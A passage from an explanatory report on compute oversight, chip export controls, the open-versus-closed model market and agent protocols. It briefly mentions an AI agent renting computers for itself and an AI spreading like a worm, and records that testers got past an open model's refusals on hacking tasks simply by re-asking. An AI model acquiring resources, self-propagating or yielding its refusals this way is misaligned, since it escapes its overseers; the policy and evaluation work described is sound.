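| 1,000 | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days |

At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $139 million. Few customers can pay that much, so a rule for jobs of this size would affect very few people who rent servers.

Running a small trained model takes far less compute than training one of the most capable models. A model needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it produces, so one with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion operations per token. An answer of 700 tokens, or about 500 words, takes 1.1 × 10^13 operations, which a good laptop can do in about a minute. A training run of 10^26 operations uses as much compute as about 9 trillion such answers. Because the laptop's owner doesn't rent computing power, no cloud provider has a record of the answer. Oversight of compute can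 therefore help a government find out who is building the most capable models, but not what people do with small ones.

### Know-your-customer checks

In 2023, American cloud providers had no duty to verify who a customer was before renting out advanced AI chips. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed checks like those banks carry out, but only for customers whose use exceeded a set number of operations. Providers would keep records, look for fraud and report customers who matched a government profile of high risk. The government could then order them to refuse particular customers.

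Egan and Heim preferred oversight through cloud providers to relying on chip bans alone. Nobody can recall an exported chip or control its later use, and a buyer can combine many small purchases into a large cluster, but a cloud provider can cut off access to a rented chip at any time. They opposed a complete ban on Chinese cloud customers because those customers would turn to suppliers that the United States could not observe. They also noted that identity checks could stop an AI agent from renting computers for itself.

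The largest cloud providers have a conflict of interest in overseeing AI developers. Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, as Amazon and Google have in Anthropic, and these developers are among their biggest customers. Auditors have failed as gatekeepers for a similar reason. For this oversight to be reliable, a provider would need to expect a penalty larger than the business it might lose, or a regulator would need to check its records independently.

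### Chip controls and the 10^26 threshold

In October 2022 the Commerce Department's export agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, began requiring licences for sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, and normally refused to grant them. For Chinese customers, Nvidia designed slower chips that stayed within the limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) tightened the rules from 17 November 2023. These controls covered shipments, so a Chinese company could still rent many of the same chips in a data centre abroad.

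The threshold of 10^26 operations came from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which also required developers to report the results of their safety tests. Under the same order, the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that American cloud providers identify all their foreign customers and report any who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. A California law of September 2025 uses the same threshold to define a frontier model.

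### The diffusion rule

A week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a much broader export rule, called the diffusion rule because it governed how AI would spread around the world. It placed few limits on close allies, kept the bans on embargoed countries and capped chip sales to most others. Small amounts of compute could still go almost anywhere, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explained. An approved operator from the United States or certain allies could also build data centres in most countries under a single authorisation.

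According to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra, the rule also extended export controls to the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but exempted published weights. A developer might therefore have needed a licence to place a closed model on a server in India, but not to publish the same weights worldwide. The exemption was practical, since a licence can't stop people from copying a file that is already public. The rule also excluded closed models that were less capable than the best open-weight model.

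Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it considered too burdensome for American companies and insulting to friendly countries.

### From banning sales to checking remote users

In January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chip sales to China, including sales of Nvidia's H200, which is a generation behind Blackwell. The conditions included know-your-customer checks. The buyer had to keep barred parties from using the chips remotely, and the applicant had to list remote users with ties to China and seven other places.

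According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by its Republican majority, the government sent Teter a draft of the conditions for H200 sales to China. He passed it to prospective customers, including Alibaba and ByteDance, collected their edits and presented their position to American officials.

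In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued guidance that data centre operators already using advanced chips in good faith could continue for the time being, the law firm Greenberg Traurig reported. In November, the bureau tightened the rules on remote access. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aims to treat remote access more like physical shipments.

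Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the main changes, which took effect on 19 November. Advanced chips now need a licence if a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, with an exception for many American buyers. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the rule also requires data centres to check who owns their customers, directly or indirectly.

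The United States has adopted part of Egan and Heim's proposal through export law. The new checks apply only to customers with ties to listed countries, so the government won't learn from them about an American start-up that trains a dangerous model on American machines.

### Tracking the chips

The Chip Security Act, a bill from May 2025, would require a way to verify where exported chips are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the possible methods as inspections, company statements and signals from the chips.

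One way to locate a chip is to measure how long it takes to answer a message from a server in a known place. Data in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away and can't be in China. The method can't determine who is using the chip or for what.

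In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor, says that Nvidia, an association member, told him privately that it could meet them. Nvidia didn't put this in writing or comment on his account.

By 5 December 2026 the main proposals had reached these stages:

| Measure | Position |
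|---|---|
| Federal reporting of training runs above 10^26 operations | Ended with the repeal of Biden's order in January 2025 |
| Identification of all foreign customers by American clouds | Still a proposal when Biden's order ended |
| Checks on remote users with ties to China or other embargoed countries | In force through the export rules of January and November 2026 |
| A law extending export controls to remote access | Through the House, not the Senate |
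| Location checks on chips (Chip Security Act) | A candidate for the annual defence bill, not yet law |
| A ban of at least 18 months on sales of Blackwell-class chips to China (AI Overwatch Act) | Cleared to join the defence bill, not yet law |

On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three export-control bills to the defence bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes his approval as the last one the plan needed. Scott held a hearing the same day on how Nvidia's chips had reached China.

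### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out computing power from Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, including to Chinese companies. The Commerce Department started investigating it in 2024 for possible export violations and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) gives the official account of what followed. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, American agents and the Singapore authorities inspected its sites, and the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation. The US government did not blacklist the company until 23 November 2026. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

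Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long denied that anyone was diverting his company's chips to China. He resigned in November 2026 after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, a former head of Megaspeed who is not related to him, and returned 11 days later. On 1 December he answered questions from two House committees in private for 11 hours. Two days later he told the Senate committee in public that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips into China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He did not say Megaspeed had done it. In his written statement, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that no company could stop smuggling alone.

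Nvidia easily passes two of the tests for a chokepoint, because it has few competitors and can refuse a sale. Its weakness is that it can see little of what happens to its chips after delivery. Huang testified that Megaspeed had not wanted Nvidia to look into some of the chips in its data centres. Nvidia's chief lawyer told the House committee that in 2025 he might not have taken a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. He also said Nvidia may not have told the manufacturers that sell servers containing its chips in Southeast Asia about a block on Alice Huang's associates. A customer that Nvidia refused might therefore have bought from one of those manufacturers.

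Nvidia also had little reason to look harder, since it earned money from every sale. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Nvidia says the government never sent it an "is informed" letter, the formal notice that a company needs a licence to supply a particular customer. The Commerce Department was suspicious of Megaspeed and could require a licence, while Nvidia had the sales records and could block the company voluntarily. The date of that block is disputed. According to the committee's summary, Nvidia's lawyer placed it in October 2025, four months later than Nvidia and the government do.

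The largest known transactions may not have involved smuggling. Reuters examined records of 110 internal approvals at Megaspeed from 2024 and 2025, covering $13.3 billion in contracts for restricted Nvidia hardware. One entry is a $1.52 billion order for 440 Blackwell systems under an agreement with Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, according to the Reuters report carried by AsiaOne as *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). Each system cost about $3.5 million, roughly the price of a rack with 72 chips. If the systems were such racks, the order covered nearly 32,000 chips, enough to perform 10^26 operations in about three months even at the speed of the older H100.

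The records don't show that hardware reached China, nor do they show who used the computing power. Apex's agreement was for compute in overseas data centres, and the export rules of the time did not fully cover such rentals. The United States blacklisted Apex together with Megaspeed. Alibaba disputes the blacklisting and says it never diverted chips in violation of American rules.

Smuggling chips and renting them remotely require different remedies. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Scott raising both, including reports that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Inspections and location checks can help against smuggling, but stopping a rental requires the cloud provider to know who the customer is and have a legal duty to act.

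The chip controls were probably making compute harder to get, despite the affair. Reuters had earlier reported that Apex paid about $4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed and other companies for compute in Southeast Asia. Alibaba would have had less reason to do this if it could have bought enough good chips at home. As with spam and the banks, controls at a chokepoint can be evaded and still make the activity they target harder. Nobody has published a reliable count of the smuggled chips.

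### Foreign clouds and scattered training

Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance run their own large clouds, and Huawei makes AI chips in China. Heim and colleagues warn that their scheme depends on many countries adopting it, because developers could otherwise move to places with weaker oversight. The November 2026 rule partly addresses this, since it applies to a foreign data centre that uses American chips even if the local government has no such rule. But it becomes less effective as other countries' chips improve, and it gives Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy Huawei's.

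Developers can also train one model at several sites. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on computers on three continents. This took about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of the American threshold, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token of training text. Distance between chips makes training slower and harder to coordinate, so the method is much less attractive for the largest models.

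If more training is split across clouds, each cloud provider would see only its own part of the job. Banks face a similar problem when a customer spreads money over several accounts, and they report to a central office that can add up the transfers. For this reason, Egan and Heim want cloud providers to cooperate with one another and with the government. They say the government should first explain how competing providers can share information without breaking antitrust law.

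### Cheaper training, and more computation at use

A fixed compute threshold covers less over time because better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that this requirement had halved about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take an eighth as many in two years, and 10,000 chips could do the training in 36 days instead of 290.

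DeepSeek's V3, the basis for its R1 model, used about 3.3 × 10^24 operations by the same estimate, a thirtieth of the threshold. Even Kimi K3 would have to train on about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, more than four times the number Alibaba reported for its Qwen3 models in 2025. A government that relied on the threshold alone could miss some of the most capable open-weight models.

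Egan and Heim expected training to become more efficient and proposed that the government review the threshold regularly. Lowering it would restore lost coverage but also bring in more companies with ordinary projects. Raising it to cover only the largest training runs is defensible if the main purpose is early warning, because the first model to reach a dangerous ability will usually need more compute than later ones. The government would have some time to prepare before models trained with less compute had the same ability.

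Thresholds are harder to apply to the compute used to run a model. Many recent models solve difficult problems by reasoning at length or by working in teams of agents, so their abilities depend partly on how much compute the user gives them. These amounts can still be small by a cloud provider's standards. A thousand copies of K3, each producing 50 tokens a second, need about 10^16 operations a second. In theory 26 of the chips in the earlier example could supply this, though in practice it would take several times as many, because chips work less efficiently when generating text. Thousands of ordinary businesses rent that much. A cloud provider can see that such a customer is running a model, but it can't tell from the bill whether the agents are testing a bank's security or breaking into it.

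Egan and Heim's scheme did not cover the computation used to run models, though they thought governments might oversee it later. A large open-weight model still needs a host or a rented server, so a cloud provider could require customers to verify their identity even for a modest job. Heim and colleagues also want cloud providers to be able to shut down an AI system that spreads from computer to computer like a worm. A provider would first need a report from a victim or signs of the attack in its own network traffic. Investigators could then use the provider's records to find the account that rented the machines.

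## 2025 and 2026: open-weight models gain volume while closed models keep the lead

The developer of a hosted model can monitor and refuse only its own customers. The use of open-weight models is hard to measure, because a company that runs a downloaded copy on its own machines leaves no public record. Researchers rely on indirect evidence, mainly downloads, new models built on existing ones, and traffic through services that route requests to different models.

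### Downloads and derivatives

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open-weight language models from November 2023 to March 2026. Lambert and Brand counted any request for a model's files on Hugging Face as a download, whether it came from a person or a program. Hugging Face gave them past figures for six large developers, and from July 2025 their own software recorded every model's total daily. Lambert campaigns for investment in American open models, so he has a reason to stress China's lead, but Hugging Face publishes the totals he uses.

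Chinese models overtook American ones in downloads in late July 2025. By March 2026 they had 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. Alibaba's Qwen family alone had 942 million, about twice as many as Meta's Llama. Among newly published adaptations of existing models, the share based on Chinese models rose from 10 percent in November 2023 to 70 percent by February 2026.

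About three-quarters of downloads were of small models, with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which an ordinary laptop can run. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had as many downloads as all the models from six other developers combined, including OpenAI, Nvidia and Moonshot. In Hugging Face's own counts, which cover every kind of model, small models have an even larger share.

Download counts are a poor measure of use. Automated systems inflate them, while a bank that downloads a model once and offers it to 50,000 employees adds only one. To adjust for model size, Lambert and Brand divide a model's downloads by those of the tenth most downloaded model in its size class at the same age. After 180 days, the larger version of OpenAI's gpt-oss had 20 times the downloads of the tenth-ranked model in its class, while DeepSeek's V3.2 never matched the tenth-ranked model in its own. American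 open models are therefore more popular in some size classes than total downloads suggest.

Routers come closer to measuring use, because they count tokens. The same report includes OpenRouter's figures for the ten most used open models each month. Among these, the Chinese share of tokens rose from 2.8 percent to more than 70 percent in 14 months. Llama's share fell from 37 percent in January 2025 to zero by August. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, released in December 2025, had 27 percent of the tokens by January, although few people had downloaded it. These shares leave out closed models, so they don't show how use of open models compares with use of Claude or GPT.

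### Tokens and money

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, compared open and closed models using OpenRouter's daily traffic and prices from May to September 2025. Open models handled 20.7 percent of the tokens and earned 4.2 percent of the revenue. In the week of 14 September, customers spent $2.7 million on Anthropic's models through OpenRouter and $76,000 on DeepSeek's, which earned the most among open models.

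OpenRouter carries only a small part of all traffic, just under 1 percent of the market for running language models by Nagle and Yue's estimate. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenRouter handled just over 100 trillion tokens in 2025, about as many as Microsoft's Azure handled in a single quarter. OpenRouter's customers are also unusual, in that many are young companies that build apps and want to try different models, and nearly half of their recent tokens went on programming. This customer mix probably makes OpenRouter's figures overstate the share of open models, though the figures also leave out everyone who runs a downloaded copy privately.

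More recent data come from a second router, the web-hosting company Vercel's AI Gateway. The *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reports that open-weight models grew from 11 percent of the router's tokens in April 2026 to 29 percent in June, but still accounted for less than 4 percent of spending. Vercel reported that in July they reached 36 percent of tokens and nearly 9 percent of spending. The growth started in May, before a government order withdrew two hosted models in June, so the order can't have caused all of it. Axios reported that OpenRouter's five most used models in July 2026 were all open-weight, so the open share there has probably grown too.

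Low prices explain most of the difference between tokens and revenue. Suppose open models handle 60 of every 100 tokens and cost a tenth as much as closed ones. If a closed token costs 1 unit, customers spend 60 × 0.1 = 6 units on open models and 40 × 1 = 40 units on closed ones. Open models then earn 6 ÷ 46, or 13 percent of the revenue. The same arithmetic, run backwards, gives the relative price for Vercel's two months:

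| Traffic | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending | Price of an open token relative to a closed one |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, May to September 2025 | 20.7% | 4.2% | 16% |
| AI Gateway, June 2026 | 29% | Under 4% | At most 10% |
| AI Gateway, July 2026 | 36% | Nearly 9% | About 18% |
| Worked example | 60% | 13% | 10% |

Open models' share of spending more than doubled in July, mainly because the average price of an open token rose relative to that of a closed one. If the July price ratio held and open models reached 60 percent of tokens, they would account for 21 percent of revenue instead of 13.

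In June, Anthropic alone received 61 percent of the spending on Vercel's gateway with 32 percent of the tokens. Closed developers also earn a great deal from sales that don't go through routers. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company's annualised revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025, and ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users that autumn. By Nagle and Yue's figures, customers spent roughly $180 million through OpenRouter in all of 2025, so even if open models took all of that spending, it would equal less than 1 percent of OpenAI's annualised revenue.

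Much of the revenue from open models goes to the companies that host them. When a customer runs a DeepSeek model through an American host, DeepSeek may receive nothing.

### Why customers pay more for closed models

Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90 percent less than closed ones with similar benchmark scores, but never accounted for more than 30 percent of the tokens in their data. Nagle and Yue estimated that average prices would fall by over 70 percent if customers switched from a closed model whenever an open one was both cheaper and better on the benchmarks. By their estimate, switching would have saved customers $24.8 billion across the whole market in 2025.

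That estimate treats benchmark scores as a full measure of quality, which they aren't. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and thinks their developers may tune them harder to the public tests. Some customers who appeared to be wasting money may therefore have been getting a better model.

A small difference in quality can justify a large difference in price. Suppose a closed model does a programming job for $2 and an open one does it for 30 cents, but the open one makes an extra mistake in one job out of 20. If each mistake takes $40 of an engineer's time to fix, the extra mistakes cost an average of $2 per job, more than the $1.70 saved. For translating product reviews, where a mistake costs little, the open model is the better buy. Demirer and colleagues found in OpenRouter's traffic that programmers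 chose models near the frontier, while people who wanted role-play or translation used much weaker ones.

Price matters more when customers choose between hosts of the same model than when they choose between different models. In Demirer and colleagues' preferred estimate, a host that cut its price by 10 percent gained slightly more than 10 percent in traffic. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, compared different models and found that a 10 percent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. Those models vary widely in quality, so the second figure doesn't measure what would happen if one developer cut its prices. Still, the two estimates together suggest that hosts of open models sell something close to a commodity and that developers of the best closed models do not.

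Habit and distrust may also hold customers back. Nagle and Yue list switching costs, brand loyalty and reluctance to use foreign models among the possible reasons, but could not separate their effects. In Demirer and colleagues' Azure data, about half of firms used only one model in a given month by mid-2025. Most of the others sent more than 90 percent of their traffic to one model and seemed to be only trying out the rest.

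### Measuring the capability lag

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers measured how much time had passed since the world's best model last scored no higher than that day's best open-weight model. This lag averaged four months. An earlier Epoch AI study found an average lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

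The estimated lag depends on what counts as "no better." Benchmark scores are uncertain, so the researchers resampled them many times and recalculated the index each time. An open model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the samples. When they instead required its score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. Kimi K2.6, for instance, scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5).

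Governments worry about hacking more than about average ability. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison of open-weight and closed models on hacking, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, some of which would require an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network that had no active defenders. The attack had 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before it.

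AISI's testers met little resistance from the open models. DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but the testers overcame its refusals by asking again. A long run against the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2 and judged it probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly behind the strongest closed American models.

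In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed models in hacking, based on Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's hacking index combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a known weakness into a working attack, according to its article on Anthropic's Mythos models.

| Ability | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
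| Advanced science questions | First half of 2024 | 27 weeks |
| Advanced science questions | First half of 2025 | 13 weeks |
| General index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| General index | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Hacking, AISI's tests | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Hacking, AISI's tests | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
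| Hacking, index of about fifteen benchmarks | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Working out how to assemble furniture from photographs | September 2026 | 7 months |

The first two rows come from Nagle and Yue. The lag shrank on science questions and in AISI's tests, but the general lag grew slightly, and the October figure for hacking is at the top of AISI's range. The tests differ, so these numbers don't establish a trend, but the lag is months rather than years in all of them.

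The true lag is probably longer than these estimates, because developers don't release every model they have. If a company uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it, and an open model matches it four months after the release, the open developers are seven months behind. The seven-month figure matters for judging who leads in AI research, but the four-month figure is more relevant to misuse by outsiders, who could not use the model before its release. AISI's method also has a smaller error that overstates the lag, because the testers did not adjust their setup to get the best out of the open models.

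### The time a limit on closed models buys

Suppose a developer offers a new model's hacking abilities only to vetted customers. If the 2026 estimates hold, anyone it turns away will be able to download a model with similar abilities about four to seven months later. If a government imposes this limit two months after the model's public release, only two to five months remain. During that time, software makers with access to the closed model can look for and fix flaws in their own products.

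Fixing flaws also takes time. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that the browser's makers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model identified the flaws being fixed and produced attacks that worked with one click on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders therefore need to use the months before an open model catches up both to find more flaws and to deliver updates faster.

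An average lag may not apply to a sudden advance. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which appeared in April 2026, was around seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's hacking index. If open models stayed four to seven months behind the old trend, they would need 11 to 14 months to match Mythos Preview. AISI also warned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open models would repeat that jump.

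Limits on closed models may also change how far open models lag behind them. They could lengthen the lag by leaving fewer closed-model answers to copy, which would make distillation harder. They could also shorten it by pushing customers towards open models, which would give investors a reason to fund better ones.

### Economic models of openness

In the study by Xu and colleagues described earlier, an app maker's experience with one developer's model gives it a reason to stay, and whatever that developer has disclosed makes it easier to switch to a rival. If both developers charge the same fee once the rival appears, the app maker stays when

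k × Q ≥ η

where Q is the work the app maker has put into adapting the first model, k is how much that experience reduces later costs, and η is how open the first model was. Charging a lower fee helps to satisfy this condition, because the app maker then does more with the model and gains more experience.

For one set of values that the paper uses as an illustration, its formulas give the developer these earnings, in arbitrary units:

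| Strategy | First fee | Openness | Earnings before the rival appears | Earnings afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose everything and let the app maker leave | 2.0 | 0.55 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Charge a high fee and disclose less | 2.0 | 0.32 | 21 | 15 | 36 |
| Charge a low fee and disclose somewhat more | 0.8 | 0.38 | 10 | 16 | 26 |

Here the developer does best by disclosing less, because keeping the customer is worth more than the business it loses at first. If k is high enough to make the low fee the best choice, a law requiring full openness could backfire. The developer could no longer hold on to the app maker, so it would have no reason to keep the fee low, and the app maker might do less with the model. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap. The trap can disappear if the app maker's experience is also useful with the rival's model.

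Nobody has measured k, and the evidence on customers is mixed. Vercel reported that DeepSeek's share of tokens on the AI Gateway rose from under 1 percent to 17 percent in one month, so many customers can switch quickly. Vercel also says that its customers with the heaviest workloads use more than 30 models on average. The Azure firms that sent nearly everything to one model look more like customers with a high k. The study also assumes that the competing models are about equally capable, so it can't explain why customers pay extra for the best one.

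*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) provides more indirect evidence from US bond yields around 47 model releases between late 2022 and 2025, 23 of them open and 24 closed. From 15 trading days before a closed release to 15 trading days after it, the yield on 30-year government bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points relative to its trend, while around open releases it rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points. Across all releases, the two movements roughly cancelled out.

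One possible explanation is that open models let many more firms invest in AI, and their borrowing raises interest rates. Investors might also expect open releases to bring faster growth or greater danger. Neither the developer's country nor the model's performance accounted for the difference. But 47 releases are a small sample, many of the 31-day windows overlap, and other news may have moved yields on the same days. In some checks, the rise around open releases was also harder to distinguish from the trend. The study is better evidence that investors distinguish between open and closed AI than of which they expect to succeed. *AI Premium*, a study of share prices, found a similar split. Shares that moved with the growth of closed-model use by paying customers earned higher returns afterwards, but there was no such premium for open-weight use.

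### The model market and the 1990s

The web beat the online services under particular conditions, and the market for models meets some of them better than others.

Switching AI models is easier than leaving AOL was before it opened its mail system, because a programmer who stops using Claude doesn't lose contact with anyone. With a router, changing models can take one line of code. Programmers still have to adapt instructions, tests and habits built around the old model, and chatbot users leave behind the personal history the service has stored. These obstacles don't grow with the number of other people who use the same model, so they protect the largest firm less than a closed mail system would have protected AOL.

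App makers, who bring customers to a model, are the nearest equivalent to the publishers that left the online services. In late 2025, an app maker unhappy with OpenAI's terms for GPT-5 could buy that model only from OpenAI or Microsoft, whereas 16 companies offered DeepSeek-V3. According to Demirer and colleagues, the number of firms selling access to models through OpenRouter grew from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025. This growth resembles the rush of small Internet providers in the 1990s and has had the same effect on prices. Each host still depends on other companies' chips, as those providers depended on the telephone companies' lines.

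The greatest difference from the early web is the cost of entry. Almost anyone could make a website in 1995, whereas a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $139 million at the prices used earlier. The final run for DeepSeek's V3 would cost about $5 million at the same prices, but that excludes staff, failed experiments and the chips themselves. Thousands of people can adapt a finished model cheaply, as they have with Qwen, but many adaptations of a weaker model are no substitute for a stronger one. By December 2025, OpenRouter had listed models from 75 open developers and 10 closed ones, and the number of closed developers had not changed since April.

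Distribution favours open models among programmers and closed ones among everyone else. A new developer can put a model on Hugging Face without negotiating with anyone, and hosting companies may offer it within days. But most people use AI through an app, and they are much more likely to know ChatGPT than Qwen. An AOL member needed only a browser to use the web, whereas an ordinary user who wants an open model needs a company to turn it into a product. That company has to compete with OpenAI's brand and Google's control of Android.

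Closed firms have little reason to keep open models out of the market. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI's success, but Azure also sells access to models from Meta and DeepSeek and earns money from the computing power whichever model customers use. AOL was in a similar position when it charged members by the hour to visit outside websites. Closed developers can make distillation harder, but they can't stop a rival from publishing weights.

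The condition about funding is the least secure. A model goes out of date within months, so somebody has to keep paying for new ones. The Internet's core technology did not go out of date that quickly after governments and universities had paid for it.

### Open, closed or divided

Those who expect open models to win can point to their rapid growth on Vercel's gateway. Open models also stayed within a few months of closed models, even as closed models improved enormously. Many jobs don't need the best model. When tokens in Demirer and colleagues' data are ranked by the capability of the model that produced them, even the model at the 90th percentile was well below the most capable one available. As models improve, the cheap ones should be able to do a growing number of jobs.

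Customers have so far kept finding new uses for better models. The price of the abilities of the best 2023 models has fallen about a thousandfold, but the average price paid per token stayed roughly constant during 2025 because customers kept moving to more capable models. If they keep doing so, the leading developers can charge high prices indefinitely, even though each model soon loses its advantage.

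The case for a closed outcome depends mostly on money. Closed developers can pay for the next training run from sales, while developers of open models usually need another reason to spend. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) uses documentation from Hugging Face to estimate what developers gain from openness. The short-term benefits covered less than half of the immediate costs, so these companies must be counting on later rewards, and they may lose patience. Meta has already turned away from open releases, and Alibaba has kept some of its strongest models, such as Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus, on its own servers.

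If all open releases stopped, existing copies would still work, but a four-month lag behind closed models would grow to 16 months after a year. The open ecosystem also depends heavily on one company, since Alibaba accounts for almost half of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked.

Open releases are unlikely to stop completely, because one well-funded developer anywhere is enough to give everyone a new open model. Nvidia publishes its Nemotron models and profits when people buy chips to run them, and Alibaba sells cloud computing that can run its models. Chinese companies can also use hosts in the United States to more easily reach American customers who hesitate to trust them. Governments could contribute too, though Xu and colleagues found that a subsidy for using models can lead a developer to raise its fee by more than the subsidy. Paying for the training of an open model would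 avoid this, since any host could then offer the model at cost.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 best fits a divided market, close to what Lambert forecast. Open models take a growing share of routine work at low prices, while closed developers keep the customers for whom mistakes are expensive. Developers that sell cheaper closed models are the most exposed to competition from open ones. Vercel reported that in July 2026 Google's share of personal-assistant tokens on its AI Gateway fell by more than half in a month, and that most of the tokens Google lost on the gateway went to DeepSeek. Anthropic, which charges more, still had the largest share of tokens.

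In such a market, developers would still see most of the highest-paying customers, such as banks and software companies. But criminals have more reason than banks to avoid screening and less reason to worry about an occasional mistake, so they will probably move to open models as soon as those are good enough.

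## November 2024 to December 2026: open protocols for agents, and who can still refuse them

Someone who runs an open-weight model without screening still needs other people's systems to get most things done. An agent can't buy a plane ticket or order a chemical unless an airline or a shop accepts its request. Since November 2024, developers have written open protocols for such requests, while websites and card networks have been deciding which agents to deal with.

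### Booking a flight through MCP

The Model Context Protocol involves three pieces of software. The application is the program the user talks to, such as ChatGPT. The server is a program that offers tools, such as a search of an airline's flights, and may run on the supplier's machines or the user's own. The client is a component of the application that handles its connection to a server, and the application has a separate client for each server.

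Suppose a user asks an assistant for a flight from Manchester to Lisbon on Friday for under £200, and the airline has an MCP server. The booking goes like this:

1. The user picks the airline from the application's directory or pastes in the server's address, and the client connects.
2. The client asks which tools the server offers. The server returns a name and a plain description for each tool and lists the information it needs. A flight search might need two airports and a date. The application passes this list to the model.
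3. Anyone may search, but booking requires an account. The server tells the client where the user can log in. She does so on the airline's own page and approves the connection, and the airline gives the client a token, a code that works as a temporary key. The token might allow bookings but no changes to her account details, and the model never needs her password.
4. The model requests a search, and the client sends it to the server. Three flights come back as text.
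5. The model proposes to book one at £164. MCP's specification recommends that a person should be able to stop any use of a tool, so the application shows her the details and waits for her approval.
6. The client sends the booking with the token. The airline charges the card on her account and returns a reference number.

Until 2026, the client and server first agreed on a version of the protocol, and the server could then keep track of the session. The project's blog describes the version of 28 July 2026 as "stateless" (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Each request now has to contain whatever the server needs to answer it, so an airline can spread requests over many machines without any machine having to keep a record of earlier requests.

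| Step | Who can keep a log | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting | Application, airline | Application, if it allows only approved servers; airline |
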